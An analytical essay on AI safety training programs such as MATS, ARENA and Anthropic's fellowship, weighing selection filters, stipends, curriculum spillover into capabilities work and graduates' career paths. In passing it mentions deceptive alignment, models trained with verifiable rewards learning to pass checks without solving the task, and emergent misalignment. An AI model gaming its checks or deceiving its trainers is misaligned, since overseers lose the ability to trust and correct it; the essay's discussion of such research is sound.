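Even perfect screening would only capture an applicant's motives at the time they apply. The workshop participant who became committed to AI safety and was working on capabilities at OpenAI a few months later would have passed a screen at the end of the workshop. People's level of concern can change, and so can their views on what helps. Someone may join a frontier lab to work on safety, come to believe that the world is better off if that lab stays ahead, and move to a team that trains larger models. They might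 still give the same answers on an application form.

A motivation screen offers little protection against the rare founder whose impact could outweigh that of the rest of a cohort. Several founders of the frontier labs would probably have passed such a screen. To catch these people, a program would have to ask what applicants would do about their concern for safety, for instance whether they think building powerful AI first is a good way to make it safe. Reasonable people in the field disagree on this, so a program that rejected applicants over their answers would be taking a side.

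MATS's risk-ranking question already rewards agreement to some extent. Applicants score high by matching the reference order, so someone who has thought carefully and reached a different view scores worse than someone who has memorized the usual one. In 2023, critics were already accusing training programs of filling the field with people who deferred too much to others. MATS replied that it encouraged fellows to argue with their mentors, had them write out the threat their project addressed, and mixed people from different streams in housing and discussion groups. Those measures can encourage disagreement among admitted fellows, but they can't restore views that the application process has screened out.

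### Choosing people already in machine learning

A program could instead pay less attention to motives and admit people who already work in machine learning. Some of them would otherwise do capabilities work, and moving them to safety slows that work. Experience is also much easier to verify than motivation. MATS made part of this case in 2023, noting that its typical fellow was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and that mentors generally picked people already involved in AI.

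The number of graduates working on capabilities doesn't show how many the program moved into or out of that work. Suppose a program trains 100 machine learning engineers, of whom 50 would otherwise have worked on capabilities and 10 on safety. Afterward, 15 work on capabilities and 60 on safety, so the program has reduced the number working on capabilities by 35. It also trains 100 physicists who would all have stayed in physics. Afterward, 10 of them work on capabilities and 60 on safety, so the program has added 10 people to capabilities work, even though a list of graduates' jobs would make the physicists look like the better choice.

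Training the physicists adds 60 safety researchers, while training the engineers adds 50, because 10 of the engineers would have worked on safety anyway. At a break-even ratio of 10, the physicists' cohort does slightly more good, equivalent to 59 added safety researchers against 53.5. The engineers' cohort does more good only if the ratio is below 4.5. These numbers leave out any skills that the 15 engineers take back to capabilities work.

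In its call for applications for winter 2027, MATS welcomed technical researchers with no experience of machine learning, but its scoring for summer 2026 favored people already in the field. Machine learning engineering made up 17.5% of the composite score, and applicants whose research was far from a stream's subject lost 40% of their research score. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, a formula fitted to mentors' rankings would give machine learning engineering no weight. If MATS lowers that weight, it will probably admit more people from outside the field. A larger share of their work, in both safety and capabilities, would be work that nobody would otherwise have done.

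## Pay, advertising and entry barriers as filters

A program can leave some of the screening to the applicants. People know their own motives better than selectors do, and someone who mainly wants an AI career may not apply if the program pays badly or asks for a lot of reading about catastrophic risk. Economists call this self-selection. Its advantage over a motivation screen is that knowing the right answers doesn't spare an applicant from giving up money or time.

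In its 2023 reply to critics, MATS described three such filters, all of which have since weakened. It paid much less than an industry internship, advertised mainly within AI safety communities, and required applicants to know about as much as an introductory safety course teaches.

### How low the stipends are

MATS said in 2023 that its median participant could earn significantly more in an industry internship, but that its grants were substantially higher than comparable academic pay. The grants could therefore deter people considering technology companies rather than those considering universities, and the typical participant was a graduate student.

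MATS paid $40 an hour in summer 2023 and cut the rate to $30, or $4,800 a month, the following winter. (A later MATS report on its alumni gives $4,800 as the summer 2023 figure, apparently by mistake.) MATS made the cut mainly to stretch its budget. Alumni had said they would have come for less, and the saving paid for about 18 more places in a cohort of 63.

In the alumni report, which covers 72 people from the first four cohorts, 30% said they would have attended with no stipend. This suggests that they did not come for the money, but someone who wanted MATS on their résumé might also attend unpaid. The survey also leaves out anyone who stayed away because the stipend was too low. When MATS asked alumni why they would have accepted so little, some mentioned savings, other funding or a job to return to, which reflect their finances more than their motives.

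Stipends have since risen. MATS paid $15,000 for 12 weeks in summer 2026 and offered the same monthly rate, $5,000, that autumn. It raised the rate to $6,400 a month for winter 2027, which matches the old $40 an hour before adjusting for inflation. Anthropic paid much more for its four-month fellowship and increased the rate again for economics and policy fellows starting in January 2027.

| Fellowship | Weekly stipend | Equivalent for a full year |
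|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | $1,250 | $65,000 |
| MATS, summer 2027 | $1,600 | $83,200 |
| Anthropic, May and July 2026 | $3,850 | $200,200 |
| Anthropic economics and policy, January 2027 | $4,615 | $239,980 |

MATS also provides housing, meals and travel, so the real gap is smaller than the difference in cash. Still, Anthropic's fellowship clearly doesn't use low pay as a filter.

### What the credential is worth

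A low stipend deters careerists only if the program as a whole is worth less to them than the alternative. Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution that MATS gives its fellows credibility with employers through a mentor's reference, a demanding selection process and often a published paper. Of the surveyed alumni who had got past a first interview for a job, 38% told MATS that the program had given them career capital employers could recognize.

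That credibility can lead to very high pay. Kidd said that people on safety teams at frontier labs earn no less than other staff, and guessed that a junior engineer there might start at about $350,000.

Suppose an engineer with no interest in safety could earn $3,850 a week elsewhere. Attending MATS in summer 2026 would have cost them $31,200 in lost pay, before counting free housing and food. A $350,000 job would pay about $150,000 a year more than their current rate. If MATS raised their chance of getting such a job by 10 percentage points, the expected gain would be $15,000 a year, enough to recover the lost pay in about two years.

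Someone who plans to work at a lower-paying nonprofit might never make up the income lost during training. Low pay could therefore discourage some of the people programs most want while barely affecting those who expect to join a frontier lab.

One advantage of equal pay within the labs is that safety researchers have no financial reason to move to a capabilities team. But it also means that taking a safety job at a lab no longer shows that someone is willing to give up money. Kidd thinks the sacrifice now comes from working at a nonprofit, though its size varies a lot. He believed that METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, offered more than $300,000 for most roles, while research scientists at FAR.AI, a safety research organization, earned perhaps $100,000 to $170,000.

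### Advertising beyond the safety community

In 2023 MATS advertised mainly through word of mouth, AI safety Slack groups, specialist job boards, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The assumption is that people who use these channels are more likely to care about AI risk. Unlike low pay, which affects who chooses to apply, advertising this way limits who hears about the program.

MATS was already trying to reach a wider audience that year by advertising on Twitter and getting a mention on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. It expected this to make the average applicant somewhat weaker, but had not yet seen large numbers of applicants from these sources.

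By early 2026 MATS had sponsored NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, and several podcasts, including The Cognitive Revolution. It also advertised on mailing lists for computational linguists and, with *Apply by Jun. 7* (2026), discrete mathematicians. Anthropic's fellowship reached a general audience too. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* presented it to technology workers as "a Shot at an AI Career." USC Viterbi's careers office promoted it in *Apply Today* (2026), which listed tracks in reinforcement learning and in machine learning systems and performance alongside AI safety.

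Kidd said in January 2026 that applications to MATS were growing by 40% to 70% a year, while the AI safety field was growing by about 25%. If applications grow by 50% a year and jobs by 25%, there will be about 70% more applicants per job after three years.

Wider advertising can bring in more motivated people but also make selection harder. Suppose a program's applicants rise from 400, of whom 300 care about AI risk, to 2,000, of whom 800 do. The program has more good candidates, but their share of the pool has fallen from 75% to 40%. It gains only if its selectors can tell who cares, and the evidence from medical schools suggests that this is difficult.

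MATS had good reasons to recruit beyond the AI safety community. It wanted more postdoctoral researchers, who made up only about 10% of its participants in 2023, and it conceded that relying on that community to reach experienced researchers didn't seem to be working. Recruiting through a few forums also favors people who already share the views common there.

### Required reading

In 2023 MATS required background knowledge at the level of AGI Safety Fundamentals, the introductory course that BlueDot Impact grew out of. MATS hoped that people who didn't care about AI risk would not want to spend weeks reading about it. It pointed out that MLAB, an earlier machine learning bootcamp, had no such requirement.

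By January 2026 the course was optional. Kidd recommended it mainly because it would help fellows choose a good project. Some mentors still expected particular knowledge. For example, an applicant to a stream on AI control might do badly without understanding deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because it is pursuing some other goal.

The first stage of the MATS application for winter 2027 included two written answers of about 200 to 600 words each and a 20-minute reasoning test that, according to MATS, needed no special preparation. Applicants who reached the empirical track's coding assessment could expect to spend three to five hours on it. Ambitious engineers expect to do similar work when applying to technology companies, so these tasks mainly filter for ability and persistence.

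Required reading was probably never a strong filter either. BlueDot's courses are free, and a week or two of study is little work for a stipend and a useful credential. A better reason to require it is that some people may find the subject uninteresting or the arguments unconvincing and decide not to apply.

### What hiring experiments found

No AI safety program is known to have randomly varied its stipend to see who applied. The best available evidence comes from three field experiments on hiring for public service, which reached different conclusions.

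In Mexico, higher pay attracted people who were both more able and slightly more motivated. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied a government program that was hiring 350 community development agents for poor and often violent areas. The program advertised a monthly wage of 5,000 pesos at 65 randomly chosen recruitment sites and 3,750 pesos at the other 41. In all, 2,254 people applied. According to J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, applicants at the higher-paying sites had earned 22% more in their previous jobs, and they scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an IQ test and 0.09 higher on a measure of public service motivation. The experiment did not examine how well people did the job.

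Higher advertised pay had the opposite effect on motivation in Uganda. For *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019), Deserranno worked with BRAC, a large nongovernmental organization, to recruit community health promoters. These women visit households to give health advice and sell products for a small profit, so their earnings vary widely. Depending on the village, leaflets said a promoter could earn up to 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), up to 30,000, or at least 7,000. The experiment covered 4,863 women, and the paper reports that higher advertised earnings attracted 36% more applicants.

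But women who had previously volunteered in health care were less likely to apply when the advertised figure was high, according to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*. Promoters recruited with the highest figure also carried out fewer checks on pregnant women and new mothers, and were about 14 percentage points more likely than the low-pay group to quit within two years. Some may have quit out of disappointment, since 200,000 shillings was the top of the range, but disappointment can't explain the difference in who applied.

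The experiment in Zambia varied the advertised career prospects instead of pay. For *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) helped the government recruit community health workers in 48 districts. Posters emphasized a career in the health service in half the districts and helping the community in the other half. Neither version mentioned a wage. The researchers collected data on 1,585 interviewed applicants and followed the 307 who started work. Everyone hired learned about the career opportunities during a year of training, so later differences between the groups should reflect who had applied and been chosen, not what the job offered them.

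The career posters attracted applicants with better exam results and somewhat less concern for others (prosociality), though the second difference could easily be due to chance. Among the people chosen, average prosociality was the same in both groups. Those recruited with the career posters made 29% more household visits over 18 months and were no more likely to leave. In their areas, the share of underweight young children fell by 25% compared with the other areas.

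Ashraf and colleagues explain the result with a model in which a person applies if

p(a, s, M) × U(a, s, M) − c > V(a)

Here *a* is ability, *s* is prosociality and *M* is the job's material benefits. *p* is the chance of being chosen, *U* is the job's value to the applicant, *c* is the cost of applying and *V* is the value of the applicant's best alternative. Very able people have good alternatives, so they apply only if they care a lot about the work. Raising *M* attracts more of them, but it also attracts less prosocial people of lower ability. A program can avoid this second group by picking the most able applicants, but not by picking at random.

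### Why the results differ

One reason is that applicants used the advertised pay to judge what the job was like. The Ugandan role was unfamiliar and combined care with sales, and women who saw the highest figure were more likely to think the role put earning money first. The pay gap was also much larger in Uganda, where the highest advertised amount was almost 29 times the lowest. In Mexico the higher wage was only a third above the lower one, and both were close to what applicants already earned.

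Selection also differed between the programs. Ugandan recruiters had only two or three applicants per vacancy on average, while Zambian panels interviewed almost five and favored those with the best exam results. The measures of motivation also differed in reliability, because past volunteering is something a person has done, while the Mexican and Zambian measures relied on what people said about themselves when applying for a job.

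MATS, like the Zambian program, could choose from many applicants. It had about 17 per offer in summer 2026 and chose mainly on research ability. The Zambian evidence suggests that it could pay more without admitting less motivated people. But the model assumes that able applicants give up a better alternative when they take the job. Most applicants in Zambia were farmers, and by 2019 only 5 of the 307 health workers had applied for training for a higher-ranked profession. An engineer who attends MATS gives up an industry salary for only 12 weeks and may earn more afterward, so an able engineer's application is much weaker evidence of their motives.

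The Ugandan result is more relevant to advertising. People who know little about a job are the most likely to judge it by its pay, and wider outreach brings in more of them. If an advertisement leads with $3,850 a week, some readers may conclude that the fellowship is mainly a route into the AI industry. A very low stipend can also give the wrong impression. One MATS alumnus who would have attended unpaid thought the stipend showed that the program was serious and expected to attract serious people.

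### Who low pay keeps out

Low pay also keeps out people who care about AI risk but have children, debts or senior jobs. An engineer supporting a family may be unable to live on $5,000 a month even with free housing, and moving to Berkeley or London for 12 weeks is harder for a parent than for a student. Kidd gave the median age of MATS fellows as 27 and said that about 20% had not completed a bachelor's degree. Low pay is only one possible reason for this, since students are also more likely to look for fellowships.

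The experienced people that low pay deters may be among those the field needs most. Kidd said safety organizations struggle to hire people who can soon lead projects or manage others, because managers at growing labs already supervise so many staff. MATS may reach some of these people through its separate residency for experienced researchers, which has up to 30 places a year.

A program can examine the applicants it rejects, but it learns almost nothing about people who never apply. MATS had heard of one person who would have applied if the stipend had been higher, but there may have been many others.

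Low pay is easier to justify as a way to save money than as a filter. Raising the stipend from $15,000 to $19,200 costs about $504,000 for a cohort of 120, which would cover stipends for another 26 fellows, though not their housing or research costs. A program could reduce the harm of low pay by keeping a modest standard stipend and paying extra to people with dependents or debts. It would then have to ask applicants about their finances, preferably after deciding whom to admit.

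## Teaching general machine learning engineering

Some people who pass every admissions filter will still take capabilities jobs, so a program may also want to limit how much it teaches them that would be useful in those jobs. This is hard because safety engineers and capabilities engineers need mostly the same skills. To find out whether a model can learn to deceive its trainers, for example, a researcher may have to train it further on chosen examples, reward it for certain behavior and write software that lets it act on a computer. A team trying to make the model more useful does all three. In a discussion of ARENA's 2023 course, one graduate wrote that giving people enough skill to work on capabilities is "basically unavoidable" for a program that produces competent technical researchers.

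### What each week of ARENA teaches

ARENA's optional first week covers PyTorch, a widely used software library for building neural networks, and the basic methods of training them. These skills are as useful for capabilities work as for safety work. Universities and free online courses also teach them, so companies have many other ways to find people who have them.

In the transformers and interpretability week, participants build and train their own version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and then study how such models work inside. Building the model is general engineering, but the rest is more specific to safety. Participants learn to trace which parts of a model carry out a task, and to train linear probes, simple classifiers that detect information in a model's internal activity. ARENA's call for applicants to its October–November 2026 course also lists models that researchers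 deliberately train to misbehave in order to study them. A company might use some of this to find faults in a product, but it isn't the main way to make a model more capable.

The reinforcement learning week is the closest to capabilities work. Besides RLHF, it now covers reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's solution to a problem, such as a math problem, and rewards the model if the solution is correct. Companies use RLVR to make models better at reasoning and coding. Safety researchers also need to understand it, partly because models trained this way sometimes learn to pass the check without solving the problem.

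The evaluations week is mixed. Participants work out how a model could cause harm and write tests for it, and they can also study AI control. But they build benchmarks and agents as well, and a company that sells agents needs people who can do both. (An agent is a model connected to tools that let it carry out tasks.)

ARENA surveyed its May–June 2026 participants on how long each week's material would have taken them to learn alone and how confident they were before and after the course. The last column is a rough judgment based on the topics.

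| Week | Time to learn alone | Example of confidence out of 10 | Use in capabilities work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals | 2.6 weeks | Using PyTorch: 4.3 to 7.0 | Nearly all |
| Transformers and interpretability | 2.4 weeks | Tracing a model's circuits: 4.3 to 7.9 | Building models: high; interpretability: low |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 weeks | Building a PPO agent: 2.9 to 7.6 | Nearly all |
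| Evaluations | 1.3 weeks | Building a language model agent: 4.5 to 8.3 | Agents and benchmarks: high; threat modeling and control: low |

PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm most associated with RLHF. Participants estimated that they would have learned the reinforcement learning week's material most slowly on their own, and that week is also the most useful to capabilities teams. A program that cut reinforcement learning to reduce spillover would lose the part of the course that seems to add the most skill.

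### How ARENA's curriculum changed

O'Rourke and McDougall, who helped run the 2023 course, divided its teaching into four chapters: 5 days on the basics, 8 on transformers and interpretability, 7 on reinforcement learning and 4 on training at scale. The chapter on scale introduced specialized chips and ways to split training across many of them. Teams that pretrain large models need this knowledge, but many safety projects don't.

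The organizers then dropped training at scale as a separate chapter and planned to move its most important parts into the other chapters. This may have reduced the overlap with capabilities work more than any later change, but they did it for teaching reasons. Participants gave the chapter a median score of 5 out of 10 for structure, and some wanted to build more from scratch instead of using ready-made libraries that hid the details.

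Concern about capabilities did influence another decision. ARENA was interested in teaching evaluations, adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model misbehave) and scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check), but in the next course it offered them only as options for participants who wanted to reproduce a published paper. It said that it wanted to work more with experts in these areas, and that high-quality teaching material on any of them might help capabilities research if it became widely available.

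ARENA was thus holding back safety topics while it continued to teach reinforcement learning. This makes some sense, because people could already learn reinforcement learning in many places, so another set of exercises would make little difference to a company. Good material on a topic that nobody else taught could make more of a difference.

In September 2024 ARENA added a week on evaluations after all, saying that evaluations had become a crucial part of AI safety and that it knew of no high-quality teaching material on them. That lack of material had previously made publishing riskier. By September 2024 the week on fundamentals was optional for people with enough deep learning experience.

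Later changes mostly followed developments in safety research. In 2025 ARENA rebuilt its exercises on agents around Inspect, a testing library from the UK AI Security Institute, because it considered Inspect the industry standard. After its January–February 2026 course, ARENA finished its largest expansion so far, which added a chapter on alignment science and material on AI control and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The new chapter includes exercises on subjects such as emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in many others. ARENA said it wanted to keep pace with technical safety research and teach the skills most in demand for it.

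ARENA's curriculum has shifted toward safety topics since 2023, though RLVR made the reinforcement learning week even more useful to capabilities teams. ARENA did not cite spillover as a reason for any of these later changes.

ARENA has relied more on careful selection of participants. When a reader commented that the 2023 course had apparently trained "a cohort of potential capabilities researchers," McDougall replied that this was a very important consideration, and that the organizers had selected strongly for people who already knew about alignment and encouraged them to mix with the alignment researchers who shared the office. Every participant also chose a final project related to alignment, although this was not strictly required.

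### Courses with more or less engineering

Redwood Research ran the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) twice in 2022. ARENA was partly modeled on MLAB, which had less safety content than ARENA. Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure's *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* (2021) describes a plan to spend one week on PyTorch, one on building transformers and one on training them. The actual course also covered reinforcement learning, interpretability and several ways to split training across many chips.

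Redwood Research's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* asked for strong programming skills and about a year of university-level applied mathematics. Applicants didn't need to have studied AI safety, but selection would strongly favor people who wanted to work on alignment or another cause within effective altruism. MLAB therefore relied on screening applicants for motivation, and the course itself included very little to separate safety from capabilities.

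Some participants were surprised that the main curriculum didn't include more about alignment. Buck Shlegeris, who helped design it, argued that alignment research on machine learning systems needs basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general, so people might as well study the systems directly and apply the knowledge later. He also thought the best curriculum for machine learning work at other organizations would be "not that different."

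ARENA publishes its exercises, while Redwood Research asks people to request access to MLAB's. Redwood gives no reason, so the restriction may have nothing to do with spillover.

A course can also teach only safety and expect students to know machine learning already. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit led by Dan Hendrycks, offers one. Such a course adds little general engineering skill, and it can reach people who might otherwise have gone into capabilities work without thinking about safety. But students still have to learn the prerequisites somewhere. *ML Safety Scholars* describes a paid nine-week summer program for undergraduates that taught machine learning and deep learning before Hendrycks's safety material, which took up about three weeks. The machine learning and deep learning parts were based on public lectures and assignments from universities and the AI company Hugging Face.

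EffiSciences' *AI Safety ML4G* describes an early curriculum for ML4Good, a bootcamp that began in France. The curriculum drew on MLAB but was meant to move some time from coding to conceptual questions. The change was modest, since most of the first week still covered PyTorch, transformers, reinforcement learning and interpretability, with one day for reviewing AI safety. ML4Good has since widened its scope to include a strategy track in its 2026 bootcamps, and it counts policy and governance professionals among its best applicants.

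Spending less of the course on coding gives graduates less skill to take to a capabilities team, but it also leaves them less prepared for experimental safety research. Someone trained mainly in concepts would have found it harder to get into MATS's empirical track in summer 2026, when technical execution counted heavily. The change makes most sense for people going into governance or strategy, who need to understand how models work but don't need to train them.

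### Teaching people what the work is for

Programs can also keep teaching engineering and teach participants to think about how it reduces risk. MATS has asked fellows to name a threat model and a theory of change in their research plans. A threat model describes how AI could cause serious harm, and a theory of change sets out the steps by which the research would make that harm less likely.

Suppose a fellow wants to develop a cheaper way to train models by reinforcement learning, and the threat model is that models learn to deceive their trainers. In the theory of change, the fellow would have to explain why cheaper training makes deception easier to detect or prevent. If the fellow cannot, a mentor has a clear reason to suggest another project. A method for detecting when a model is cheating on its training tasks would fit this threat model much better.

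But research with a plausible theory of change can still spill over into capabilities, as RLHF did. A stricter plan would also require the fellow to consider what a company could gain from the results, how soon someone else would produce them, and whether to publish everything. Even then, fellows can usually find a way to justify a project they have already chosen.

ARENA has tried to connect its coding exercises to their purpose. After the 2023 course, O'Rourke and McDougall planned for participants to read about reward misspecification, which means rewarding a model for something other than what its designers want, while implementing RLHF. Someone who learns the technique alongside its failures may be more likely to see it as a safety problem. The organizers admitted that it was hard to measure whether they had improved participants' views, because there was no correct answer to compare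 them with.

There is some evidence that participants become more committed to safety during these courses. Among ARENA's May–June 2026 participants, average confidence that technical AI safety was the right career for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10. McDougall has argued that bootcamps make graduates more competent and also more likely to choose safety over capabilities, because they meet people in the field. McDougall quit a job to work on alignment after attending MLAB. If that experience is common, removing the engineering could backfire, because many people come for the technical training and meet the community through it.

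### How much skill a course adds

ARENA's material is free online, but many participants think they wouldn't learn it by themselves. TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, taught much of ARENA's curriculum in full-day Saturday sessions over 14 weeks in Sydney and Melbourne in 2025. Of its 21 participants, 19 completed the program. They put their chance of finishing the ARENA curriculum independently at 41.8% on average, and nine put it at 30% or lower.

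If those estimates are right, about 8 of the 19 would have finished the curriculum alone. But the comparison isn't quite fair to self-study, because TARA left out reinforcement learning for lack of time, so its participants had not finished the whole curriculum either. They also made their estimates just after a course they had enjoyed, and its organizers were looking for funding to run another.

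Participants who would have finished alone still save time. The May–June 2026 ARENA participants estimated that learning everything by themselves would have taken 9.6 weeks, compared with five on the course, a saving of 4.6 weeks. If they had the same 41.8% chance of finishing as TARA's participants, the average gain would be

0.418 × 4.6 + 0.582 × 9.6 ≈ 7.5 weeks of independent study

This figure is rough because it combines two groups and counts time saved and knowledge gained in the same unit. ARENA's participants were probably more likely to finish on their own, since they had passed a coding test and an interview and TARA's had not. Still, a course seems to add about two months of learning. Much of the gain comes from getting people to do the work at all. One ARENA participant thought its main benefit was providing "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen."

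Two months of learning is short compared with a career, and a company can train its own recruits. Suppose 26 people finish a course and 23 go into safety and 3 into capabilities, which is close to the 8:1 ratio reported for MATS alumni. Suppose also that they would all have taken the same jobs without the course. If the course improves everyone's work equally, and the break-even ratio is 10 capabilities researchers to one safety researcher, the three capabilities researchers cancel 1.3% of the benefit.

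That percentage doesn't depend on how much the course teaches, because halving the engineering content would halve both the benefit and the harm. Changing the curriculum improves the balance only if it removes skills that help capabilities work much more than safety work. On these numbers, a skill would have to be about 77 times as useful to the capabilities researchers as to the safety researchers before leaving it out did more good than harm, or about 8 times as useful at a break-even ratio of 1. Training at scale might pass the lower threshold, but reinforcement learning probably would not.

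The case for teaching less is stronger when the skills change which jobs people can get. A physicist who could not have joined a frontier lab before a bootcamp may be able to afterward. The 2023 ARENA graduate who called the overlap unavoidable also saw a good chance of working in capabilities the following year. They would mostly have preferred alignment, but they had gone several months with little or no funding, and capabilities seemed better than trading or other jobs outside machine learning. Either less training or a few months of funding would have made this outcome less likely.

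Publishing the material carries a different risk, because a program can't choose its readers the way it chooses its participants. By 2023 the site that hosts ARENA's exercises had received more than 2,800 unique visitors. If equal numbers of readers work on safety and capabilities, and the break-even ratio is 10, a skill does net harm once it is more than 10 times as useful to capabilities work as to safety work. The threshold for the imagined class is 77 times. Readers who work in capabilities can easily find the basics elsewhere, so a careful program should think hardest about publishing new material that has no good substitute.

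### When AI agents write the code

The value of engineering skill is changing because AI can now do much of the work. On November 20, 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimization tasks. In a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models succeed about half the time on those that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. For comparison, each of ARENA's new sets of alignment science exercises takes a participant one or two days.

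Someone who has learned to write PPO from memory therefore has a smaller advantage than they would have had in 2023, because both safety and capabilities researchers can now ask an agent to write it. This lowers both the benefit and the spillover of teaching people to code. The balance between them is roughly unchanged, but spending five weeks of a participant's time on it is harder to justify.

AI might also make courses less necessary by helping people study alone, but ARENA's surveys show little sign of this. Participants in September 2024 estimated that learning the material independently would take 10.2 weeks, compared with 9.3 weeks in spring 2025 and 9.6 weeks in mid-2026. The curriculum grew over that time, which may hide some effect. An AI tutor can explain a difficult exercise, but it can't provide a course's fixed schedule or other participants.

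Understanding models may stay valuable longer than being able to write code. Agents make mistakes, and a researcher who has built a training process by hand is more likely to notice when an agent has tested the wrong thing or produced a result that is too good to be true. Shlegeris's original argument for MLAB was also about understanding the systems. But METR found that models are also improving at tasks that are hard to score, so this advantage may not last either.

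Programs could respond by teaching people to direct AI agents. ARENA's mid-2026 participants most often asked it to add topics that included agentic coding workflows, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), scalable oversight and more on AI control. Directing agents is as general a skill as programming, but it could be more useful at a frontier lab, where one person may have far more computing power and access to unreleased models. Suppose the skill were ten times as useful to the three capabilities researchers in the class of 26 as to the others. At a break-even ratio of 10, those three would cancel about 13% of the benefit of teaching it, instead of 1.3%, so teaching it would still be worthwhile. It would not be worthwhile at a ratio of 1.

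## Steering graduates toward or away from AI companies

Program staff can't choose graduates' employers, but they decide whom participants work with, who can vouch for them and which jobs they hear about. Those decisions affect how many graduates join frontier labs and what they do there.

### How a program influences where people work

Mentors probably have the most influence on where graduates work. A MATS fellow spends about three months on a mentor's research, learns how the mentor's organization works and may leave with a reference that people there trust. Adam Kaufman, then a Harvard student, did MATS at Redwood Research, took time off from his degree and has worked at Redwood since. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, he says the chance to intern there was necessary for getting the job. A mentor at a frontier lab can lead a fellow to a job there in the same way, even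 without trying to recruit anyone.

People mentored by AI company staff don't always take jobs at AI companies. Marius Hobbhahn's mentor at MATS was Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic. Hubinger supported Hobbhahn's plan to start Apollo Research, and Hobbhahn says Apollo would not exist without MATS.

Funding after the program also affects where people go. An extension of 6 to 12 months lets a fellow keep doing research instead of taking the first job on offer. Hobbhahn recalled that a personal grant had removed his doubts about whether safety research was financially responsible. One 2023 ARENA graduate, by contrast, was considering capabilities work after months with little funding. But an extension with a lab mentor can strengthen a fellow's ties to that lab.

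Shared offices and career advice steer people mainly by introducing them to others in the field. Gabriel Wu attended a bootcamp on the inner workings of models, where he met the people around Constellation's office in Berkeley. He later worked with the Alignment Research Center, a safety research nonprofit, and several people eventually persuaded him to join OpenAI, where he works on alignment. Neel Nanda expected to go into finance until a call with 80,000 Hours put him in touch with people doing safety research, including at labs. He almost accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but did three safety internships instead and then joined Anthropic.

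Bergal chose these accounts to illustrate successes, so they can't show how often such influences matter. Her team's broader 2023 survey asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. Without prompting, 20% put 80,000 Hours among their top four influences, compared with 2% each for MATS and Redwood's bootcamps. MATS was small in 2020–2022, the main period the survey covers, and many respondents came through organizations that do field-building themselves. Still, a program that plans its curriculum in detail but not its career advice may be neglecting a stronger influence on graduates' careers.

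80,000 Hours also recruits for particular jobs. *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* (2026) advertises for someone to find more candidates, partly through partnerships with fellowships. About half the people hired through its searches had never been in its database.

### When a lab runs the fellowship

A fellowship run by a lab combines training with a long job trial. Anthropic started its fellowship as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, each matched with a mentor from the company. Anthropic says over 35% of past fellows went on to work there full-time on AI safety. In its advertisement for economics and policy fellows, it says 25–50% of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer. Anthropic has also helped fellows find safety work elsewhere.

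The arrangement makes sense as recruitment, and even a company with no interest in safety could find it worthwhile. Each fellow's stipend comes to about $65,000 over four months, and Built In reports a further budget of roughly $15,000 a month for computing and other research costs, which brings the total to about $125,000. If 35% of fellows join, Anthropic spends around $357,000 for each person it hires, not counting mentors' time. This is close to Kidd's guess at one year's pay for a junior engineer at a lab. In return, Anthropic sees four months of each candidate's work and gets research from the fellows it doesn't hire.

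The 35% figure describes the jobs people took when they joined, not what they would otherwise have done. A fellow adds to safety work if they would have stayed in another field, but has only changed employers if they would have gone to a safety nonprofit. The figure also comes from past cohorts. The fellowship's tracks outside AI safety, such as reinforcement learning, teach skills that capabilities teams want.

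Habryka's test is whether a program mostly puts people where incentives favor building more powerful AI. A lab's fellowship does badly on this test because the lab both trains the fellows and decides whom to hire, and its staff usually own shares whose value depends on commercial success. An independent program with some lab mentors does better, especially if its other mentors can also offer jobs.

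Habryka called this the best short version he had and did not claim that one sentence could classify every program. This short version can mislead about individual jobs. For example, someone who protects a lab's models from theft may own shares in the company, but their work could reduce risk even if the company is reckless.

### The dispute over working at labs

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in 2024) recommends lab jobs in safety research, governance, information security and the design of rules for releasing models safely. People in these jobs can study stronger models and use more computing power, and they work alongside the staff who would have to put their ideas into practice. The article advises readers to avoid most other lab roles, including sales, fundraising, human resources and research on larger models, unless they have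 great confidence in the company's leadership.

Joe Carlsmith chose to join Anthropic in November 2025, after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he would help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude, and the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He believed Anthropic was probably good for the world overall, but was less sure of this than he would have liked. He didn't treat this as decisive, because he thought a person can do good inside an organization that does harm.

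Carlsmith took seriously the concern that Anthropic already employs too much of the AI safety field's talent. Such concentration can lead to groupthink, make people reluctant to criticize the company and leave the field exposed if the company goes wrong. He joined the company anyway, partly because he thought his work was best done there. A training program has more reason to worry than Carlsmith did, because its staff can see when half a cohort is heading to the same employer, even though each fellow's decision may be reasonable by itself.

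Opinions differ more about jobs that directly advance capabilities. For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take such jobs, and received 11 answers. The answers are several years old (one respondent wrote about GPT-4 as if it had not yet come out), but they show that informed people disagreed widely.

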